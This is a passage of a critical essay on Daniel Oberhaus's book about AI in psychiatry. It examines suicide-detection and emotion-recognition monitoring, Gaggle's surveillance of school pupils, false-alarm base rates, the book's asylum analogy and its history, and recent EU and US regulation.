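Crisis Text Line, the counselling service whose triage software Oberhaus praises, fits this description best. Its founder and former chief executive had also founded a company that made chatbots for call centres. Oberhaus says the charity gave that company data from its conversations with people in distress, some of them suicidal, in return for shares. The charity had removed names and other identifying details, but he notes that it is often surprisingly easy to work out whose data they are. People had chosen to text the service, but he says none of them knew about or agreed to this use of their words.

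Oberhaus uses Facebook as his example of monitoring that reaches people who never asked for help. He told TWiT that the company runs a suicide detection algorithm on its American users, and that the EU banned the algorithm over privacy. The only way he mentions for Americans to refuse is to stay off Facebook. Asked whether the algorithm prevents suicides, he said that nobody outside the company knows, because Facebook doesn't publish the data.

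Oberhaus told his interviewers that similar software is running in offices, prisons and courthouses, and suggested that employers like it because happy workers get more done. But he named no employer or product and gave no results, so it is hard to judge how common it is in workplaces. An employee would presumably find it difficult to refuse software on a work computer.

Emotion recognition could extend monitoring to anyone in front of a camera. Oberhaus traces it to a study in Papua New Guinea, which from his description must be the psychologist Paul Ekman's. Ekman showed photographs of faces to people who had little contact with outsiders, and they matched the faces to the same emotions as Americans did. Oberhaus objects that they had to pick the emotions from a short list, which made agreement look more universal than it was. Developers still used the resulting categories to train machines.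 Oberhaus says a large review of the research later concluded that the method doesn't work, and that Microsoft shut down its own project.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues are much more optimistic than Oberhaus, and think AI can assess depressed mood and even acute suicide risk from a person's face, speech and movement. The two views are partly compatible, because a program might detect that a patient's face moves less than it did last month, which can be a symptom of depression, without claiming to know what the patient feels. Oberhaus's criticism is strongest against software that names a stranger's emotion.

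### From reading moods to changing them

A platform that can detect a low mood could respond by changing what the user sees. Psychiatrists have tested versions of this. In a randomised trial co-authored by Aranovich, a phone app chose therapeutic material to suit the patient's current behaviour, measured the result, and adjusted. Patients with depression who used it did better than those who got the usual treatment. A smartwatch for people with PTSD vibrates gently to wake the wearer from a nightmare.

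These patients wanted to get better and knew what the device was for. Oberhaus worries that a company could run the same kind of loop on its users for its own purposes. He compares digital platforms to an environment that shapes the people in it, drawing on Dawkins's idea of the extended phenotype. Dawkins argued that an organism's phenotype, or observable traits, extends beyond its body, so a beaver's dam is as much an effect of the beaver's genes as its tail is.

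The analogy is a little awkward, because beavers build their own dams, while most people have no say in how Facebook works. Dawkins also wrote about parasites that benefit by changing their host's behaviour, which seems closer to what Oberhaus fears.

Oberhaus warns of "soft totalitarianism," the mass manipulation of moods. This would require the technology to work quite well, and the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't. But inaccurate monitoring can still affect people, and it already does in American schools.

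### Schools

School monitoring software reads what pupils write, so it mostly isn't digital phenotyping. The best documented product is Gaggle, which covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 American school districts. Bryan and Lurye (2025) explain how it works in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*. An algorithm scans whatever a pupil types or searches for on a school laptop, or on a personal device while logged in to a school account, at any hour. If it finds signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. They alert the school if they think the problem might be serious, and in rare emergencies, when nobody at the school answers, they may call the police.

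In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) studied the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils online and found that 12 offered round-the-clock monitoring. Ten said they used AI to flag pupils, but only six mentioned a team of human reviewers.

Families often can't refuse. In Owasso, Oklahoma, a father found out about Gaggle only when he asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop to school, and the district said no. His daughter stopped searching for anything personal, including questions about her period. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher who didn't know the school was testing Gaggle promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, and the software reported what one pupil had disclosed. Durham stopped using Gaggle in 2023.

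In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of the district. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that it sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Over 200 of these nonissues came from homework. One pupil said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

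In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law that lets officials have a person examined against their will. Some of the children may have been in real danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

Many school staff think the software is worth using. A Vancouver counsellor called it "good for catching suicide and self-harm", though pupils find ways around it once they know about it. Officials in Lawrence say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle has said it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital rights group EFF, a critic of the company, points out that Gaggle devised the measure itself. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring reduces suicide or violence. The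 counsellors may be right about individual pupils, but without a comparison nobody can say how many would have got help anyway.

Parents can also buy this kind of monitoring. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* describes MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's messages and has flagged more than 1.5 million cases of possible imminent suicide risk. No independent researchers have checked how many of those cases involved real risk.

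### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate tool will produce mostly false alarms if the problem it screens for is rare. The following example is illustrative and doesn't come from the book.

Suppose a district has 10,000 pupils, of whom 100 are at risk of suicide. Its software flags 80% of the pupils who are at risk (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 95% of those who aren't (its specificity).

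- Of the 100 pupils at risk, it flags 80 and misses 20.
- Of the other 9,900, it wrongly flags 5%, or 495.
- It therefore flags 575 pupils, and 80 / 575, or about 14%, are at risk.

These figures are generous. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 96% for predicting self-injury without suicidal intent. If 100 pupils in the same district were at risk of such self-injury, software this accurate would find 51 and wrongly flag 396 others, so about 11% of its flags would be right.

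The largest recent review, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), covers 53 studies and 35 million records, mostly medical records rather than phone data. It concludes that the algorithms were no better than older risk questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening.

They also calculated how one algorithm would perform on different groups, assuming that it was ten times as likely to flag someone who would go on to harm themselves as someone who wouldn't. Among people who had just left hospital after self-harm, 66% of flags for further self-harm within a year would be right. In the general population, 0.1% of flags for suicide would be right. A tool that is useful in a clinic can therefore become almost useless when someone applies it to everybody, even if the algorithm and the diagnosis are sound. This is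 a better argument against spreading these tools beyond the clinic than what Oberhaus says about the DSM.

### When is a false alarm acceptable?

A tool whose flags are wrong 86% of the time may still be worth using. If counsellors in the example talked to 575 pupils chosen at random, they would expect to meet about six at risk. If they talked to the 575 pupils flagged by the software, they would meet 80. At half an hour each, the conversations would take about 290 hours, and most of the other 495 pupils would lose little more than time. The same software would be indefensible if each flag sent a police officer to the pupil's door.

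*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* describes a more promising use. Researchers in New South Wales, Australia, built a model for about 28,000 people receiving treatment for opioid dependence. It picked out about 5,160 a month for further screening or help, and the researchers think this would probably be more cost-effective than screening everyone. These people were already patients in a high-risk group, and a flag would lead to an offer of care. The model would still miss about three in ten of those who went on to harm themselves, so clinicians couldn't assume that unflagged patients were safe.

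Some chatbot companies respond to an alarm by first checking with the user. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools that scans everything pupils type to it. If it detects possible suicidal talk, it tells the pupil that it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil says yes and confirms a serious problem, the chatbot provides a standard set of questions about suicide risk, a crisis line number and help with writing a safety plan, while the system alerts school staff by email and text. If the pupil says no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. This process should prevent many false alarms from reaching the school, but a pupil can't keep the conversation private by saying no.

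Monitoring also harms pupils whom the software never flags. All 10,000 lose some privacy, and some will stop looking for help online, as the girl in Owasso did. Schools could also spend the money on counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, which Bryan and Lurye say is about the cost of one more counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 study of school monitoring for the research institute RAND, told them that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools that have too few counsellors to respond.

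## In what sense would the monitored world be an asylum?

A school that buys monitoring software but has nobody to answer the alerts watches its pupils without treating them. Oberhaus thinks asylums eventually did much the same with their patients, and his book's title depends on the comparison.

Oberhaus told TWiT that people once dealt with madness by keeping the mad out of sight, in prisons or outhouses. In the nineteenth century, well-meaning reformers decided that asylums could heal people. This worked for a few decades, but patients kept arriving until the asylums were overwhelmed and returned to a custodial role, holding and watching people instead of treating them. Oberhaus believes "something similar is happening now" and that it is harder to see "because it's not physical."

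He is also thinking of what asylum patients lost, including their freedom, privacy, dignity and most of their say over their own lives. He argues that, even without walls, monitoring can take these from people in homes, schools, offices and courts. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The dawn of the era of the AI therapist* (2026) quotes his warning that "we may all find ourselves patients in an algorithmic asylum administered by digital wardens."

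So the analogy contains two complaints, one about neglect and one about control. When the journalist Jacob Ward suggested on TWiT that the asylum meant warehousing people with digital tools instead of helping them, Oberhaus agreed, but then talked mostly about surveillance. The difference matters because hiring more counsellors would help a pupil whose alert nobody answers, but not one who has stopped looking things up because the school monitors their searches.

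### Is the history right?

Oberhaus's outline is right, though reform began a little earlier than he says. The York Retreat, which the Quaker merchant William Tuke opened in England in 1796, became a model for American asylums. Its patients lived in something like a family household, with regular work and little physical restraint.

It is less clear that the early asylums went "really, really well". Their superintendents reported very high cure rates, but in the 1870s Pliny Earle, a superintendent in Massachusetts, showed that they had been counting recoveries rather than people, so a patient who recovered three times counted as three cures. Oberhaus could have used this example, since he complains that today's companies make large claims for their products on weak evidence.

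Oberhaus told TWiT that he believed the number of American asylum patients peaked in the 1930s, and asked his hosts to check. The peak is usually dated to 1955, when state and county mental hospitals held about 560,000 people. Progressive Geographies' *Michael Rembis, Writing Mad Lives in the Age of the Asylum* (2025), a notice of Rembis's history, counts 579 public and private asylums by the 1940s, holding about one in 280 Americans. With the 1940 population of 132 million, that would be roughly 470,000 people, so the total had not yet peaked.

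The mistake does little harm to the analogy. If anything, the later date helps it, because asylums kept growing for decades after most had stopped curing many patients. Oberhaus also places the mass discharge of patients around the Kennedy administration, but numbers had begun to fall in the mid-1950s, soon after the first antipsychotic drug arrived. Kennedy's 1963 law was meant to replace the hospitals with community clinics, but the government built far fewer than it had planned.

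Oberhaus oversimplifies when he calls the asylum a victim of its own good intentions, because money also contributed to its failure. When states took over the cost of asylum care, counties could save money by moving old people with dementia from local poorhouses to state asylums, where doctors could do little for them.

The analogy needs adjusting for cost. An asylum could run out of beds, but software can monitor another 10,000 pupils at little extra cost. Schools instead run short of people to respond to what it detects. Asylums declined from treatment into custody over decades, but a school can start with custody, monitoring pupils without treating them, on the day it installs the software.

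Oberhaus also argues that psychiatry falls for a new "magic bullet" every few decades. He told SecureTalk that lobotomy and electric shock therapy came first, then drugs, and now AI. That pattern is a good reason to ask for evidence early, but the three earlier treatments did not turn out equally badly. Doctors abandoned lobotomy, while electroconvulsive therapy is still one of the most effective treatments for severe depression.

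### Confinement and compulsion

The monitored world mostly lacks the asylum's confinement. Hundreds of thousands of people lived in locked wards, some for most of their lives, and being monitored through a phone is not comparable. Progressive Geographies also describes the asylum as a place of refuge as well as of incarceration and abuse, whereas monitoring software does not house or feed anyone.

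But an alert can lead to real confinement. In Polk County, about one alert in seven ended in an involuntary hospitalisation. Lurye also reports that a 13-year-old in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans while chatting with classmates, after friends had teased her about her tan. The school's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest and 20 days at an alternative school. It also ordered a psychological evaluation, although the software had flagged a threat of violence, not a mental disorder.

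How much compulsion there is depends heavily on the setting:

| Setting | Can the person refuse? | What can follow an alert? |
|---|---|---|
| A wellness app that an adult chose | Yes, by deleting it | Usually a suggestion to call a crisis line |
| Facebook in the United States | Only by leaving Facebook | An offer of help, or a call to the emergency services |
| An office computer | Probably not, without trouble at work | Unclear, since Oberhaus gave no cases in his interviews |
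| A school laptop | Often not | A talk with a counsellor, discipline, a police visit or an involuntary examination |

The word "asylum" fits the last row fairly well but barely fits the first. Someone who confides in a chatbot and later deletes it has used a private service, good or bad. Oberhaus told TWiT that he objects to everyone being "forced to like participate in these systems" just because they might help one child, and most chatbot users are not forced to participate.

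The rows can overlap, though. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. Many parents would want this, but it also means a teenager who chooses to open a chatbot may be using a monitoring system without thinking of it as one.

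### Observation and labelling

The monitored world most resembles an asylum in how people are observed, and in some ways software can observe more than asylum staff could. An attendant could watch patients on the ward but could not read a letter that a patient had written and torn up, whereas school software can flag a draft that a pupil never sends.

People also tell machines things they would keep from an attendant. Oberhaus described to TWiT a 2014 University of Southern California study, funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, in which people talked to an on-screen therapist. He said the participants were veterans, and that those who believed they were talking only to a machine disclosed more than those who believed a human was behind it. Vince Lahey, an Arizona man interviewed for KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, said much the same about the chatbots he uses: "I don't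 care about their perception of me."

Data from a therapy app can outlast the conversation, and a user can delete the app without knowing who still has the record. In March 2026, KFF Health News found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store. The makers of several said in their App Store listings that they neither tracked identifiable data nor shared it with advertisers, but the privacy policies on their own websites described doing so. Two of the companies said the policies contained errors and promised to correct them. The founder of another app said an investor had advised him not to rule out advertising, because the data was "the most valuable thing about having an app like this".

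The monitored world resembles an asylum less closely in how it labels people. An asylum patient had a diagnosis that everyone in town might know about. A flag from monitoring software is not a diagnosis, and a counsellor can dismiss it in minutes. But the patient at least knew that the label existed. Researchers and policy advocates told KFF Health News that if apps share psychiatric data with social media firms, dubious treatment companies could target the users, or sellers could charge them different prices because of their health. Those users would have no obvious way to find out why they were targeted or charged differently.

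### Can people get out?

Oberhaus contrasts an algorithm with a psychiatrist, whom a patient can question or leave. The contrast holds for an ordinary outpatient, but an asylum patient usually couldn't leave a psychiatrist either.

A comparison with patients held in hospitals against their will today would serve his argument better. In the United States, these patients have a right to a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) that a state cannot simply confine someone who is not dangerous and can live safely outside. Patients won these protections because confinement so obviously takes away liberty. Monitoring doesn't confine anyone, so a pupil has no hearing at which to argue that the software should stop reading her messages. She is much freer than a committed patient but has fewer formal ways to object.

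### Has AI made the world an asylum, or might it?

Oberhaus's claim varies in strength. In his subtitle, AI has already "made" the world an asylum. MIT Press's description, which New Books in Psychology's *Daniel Oberhaus, "The Silicon Shrink"* (2025) reproduces, says only that the attempt to use AI in psychiatry has "created the conditions" for one, and that it is "not too late to change course". In the book, Oberhaus writes that we "may" all become patients, but also that the asylum is already everywhere. He told SecureTalk that a warning about being "on the verge" of a monitored asylum might have sounded crazy six years earlier.

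Oberhaus is also inconsistent about what people should do. Early in the TWiT interview he said that "we shouldn't be using AI in psychiatry, writ large". Later he said it was not his opinion at all that people should stop using it, that some are definitely benefiting, and that he wouldn't tell them to quit, just as he wouldn't tell someone to stop taking prescribed pills.

Some of these apparent conflicts are easy to reconcile. Oberhaus can oppose a school district's decision to install software without telling his barber to give up ChatGPT. He can also believe that the equipment for mass monitoring is already in place while its worst effects are still to come. That some people benefit doesn't undermine the analogy, because some people found refuge in real asylums.

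But "made" is too strong, and "created the conditions" fits the evidence much better. Many American schoolchildren are under compulsory observation, and a small number have been through something that a nineteenth-century asylum patient would recognise. For most other people, the monitoring is partial and often inaccurate, and it has had no documented psychiatric consequences. Kirkus Reviews (2024) calls the book an "extended cautionary tale", which also describes how Oberhaus talks about it when he isn't defending the title.

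### Do users have more power than Oberhaus allows?

Drayson recommends the book as a primer but thinks Oberhaus could have taken its argument further. Historians of technology often treat users as helping to shape what a technology becomes, and she finds too little of this in the book, even though its own stories offer material for it. She hopes users will keep surprising inventors, as ELIZA's users surprised Weizenbaum.

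The book also left her wondering about a different aim for the technology. Early computing theorists were interested in feedback as well as control, and feedback might support systems that help people understand and govern themselves. She says it wouldn't be fair to expect Oberhaus to have covered this.

The rise of ChatGPT as a therapist supports her. Insel told KFF Health News that OpenAI engineers had estimated that 5% to 10% of users relied on it for mental health support, when it had about 800 million users. That would be 40 to 80 million people, around a hundred times the population of American mental hospitals at their peak. Nobody ordered them to use ChatGPT this way. They use it to get something they want, for reasons that range from price to embarrassment, and an analogy with the asylum explains this poorly.

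Users decided to use a general chatbot as a therapist, but OpenAI decides what it stores, how it responds to talk of suicide and whom it tells. Users also have little influence over a product when somebody else is the customer, as with Gaggle, whose customers are school districts. Pupils have surprised Gaggle's makers by finding ways around the software, but that gives the company a reason to improve it rather than to give pupils a choice. Drayson's criticism therefore applies best to apps that people choose, where the asylum analogy was already weakest.

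### Oberhaus's remedies

Most of the reforms that Oberhaus proposes would be useful, but they would not all give people a way out.

Clinical trials would show which tools help. Drayson notes that American regulators waived the trial requirement for many mental health apps during the pandemic, and that trials are only now starting. But a good result might make the tools harder to refuse. If a trial showed that scanning laptops prevented suicides, few schools would let a pupil opt out.

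An explainable algorithm would let a patient or a psychiatrist challenge a recommendation. Oberhaus worries that psychiatrists will defer to software they can't question, as he says some radiologists have begun to do. The explanation for a school alert is often easy to find. In the Lawrence case, the pupil could see that the words "mental health" in a college essay had set off the software, but she needed a way to make the school stop, which the explanation didn't give her.

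Public registries of the monitoring each district and employer runs would be more useful than they sound, because people can't object to monitoring they don't know about. A registry could have warned the father in Owasso and the teacher in Durham.

Open data is harder to reconcile with the stronger privacy Oberhaus also wants. Independent researchers need records to check a company's claims, but he warns that removing names often doesn't make people anonymous. A possible compromise is to let approved researchers analyse the records on a secure system without taking copies.

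Accountability laws could protect vulnerable users better but also lead to more monitoring of everyone, which Oberhaus wouldn't like. He points out that nobody is sure who is responsible when an algorithm's advice causes serious harm. Courts are beginning to consider this question. KFF Health News counted at least a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over users who died by suicide or went to hospital, and OpenAI denies that its product caused the harm. If companies lose such cases, they will have a strong reason to scan every conversation for danger signs and to report more of what they find.

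### How far the law has moved

The European Union has gone furthest in restricting emotion recognition. Its AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, two days before Oberhaus's book came out. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly, so software to detect depression or burnout among employees or pupils remains illegal.

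The ban alone would not end the digital asylum in workplaces and schools, because it covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices or the way a person types. The guidelines exclude software that analyses the content of what somebody writes. A European employer may not infer a worker's mood from typing speed, but the ban would not stop a school from scanning essays for signs of despair, as Gaggle does. Other EU law, especially on data protection, might. Oberhaus says the EU banned Facebook's suicide algorithm, but Facebook itself left EU users out when it expanded the system in 2017, because of privacy rules on sensitive data.

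American states have focused on chatbots. According to KFF Health News, Nevada, Illinois and California have passed laws that forbid apps from describing their chatbots as therapists. These laws address a real deception, since "therapy" is not a legally protected term and some apps use it in their names while denying in the small print that they provide it. A 2025 Utah law also restricts companies from selling or sharing what users tell a mental health chatbot.

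Illinois went further in August 2025, when it barred licensed therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. The law governs therapy, so it presumably does not stop a school district from running similar software on thousands of pupils who never agreed to it. This is rather odd from Oberhaus's point of view, since therapists have training and a duty of confidentiality, and their clients might agree to the software's use.

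Little has changed at the federal level. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told KFF Health News that federal patient privacy protections don't apply to these apps. Charlotte Blease blames the shortage of good trials partly on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which she says has not told developers how to test their products. A spokesperson for the health department replied that companies must show "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" before they sell AI products covered by the agency's rules. Many developers avoid those rules by calling their apps wellness products. Insel, who has spent years promoting digital psychiatry, said he worries that "there's just no framework for any of this."

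Companies can even be worse off under the present system if they submit to testing. Oberhaus complained to TWiT in June 2025 that anyone could download Woebot while it was still seeking FDA approval. Woebot shut down its app at the end of that month, which its founder attributed largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. ChatGPT remained available, though nobody had submitted it for approval as a therapist.

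Congress could still override the states. Ward worried about a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Oberhaus's list of remedies, as Drayson reports it, does not include a right to refuse monitoring. Even if lawmakers adopted every remedy on the list, a pupil in Owasso might know that Gaggle was running, understand why it had flagged her and have good evidence of how often it was wrong, but still be unable to turn it off. A right to refuse would have to come with a practical alternative, such as permission to bring an unmonitored laptop, because a pupil who needs the school's computer for homework can't really refuse the software on it.
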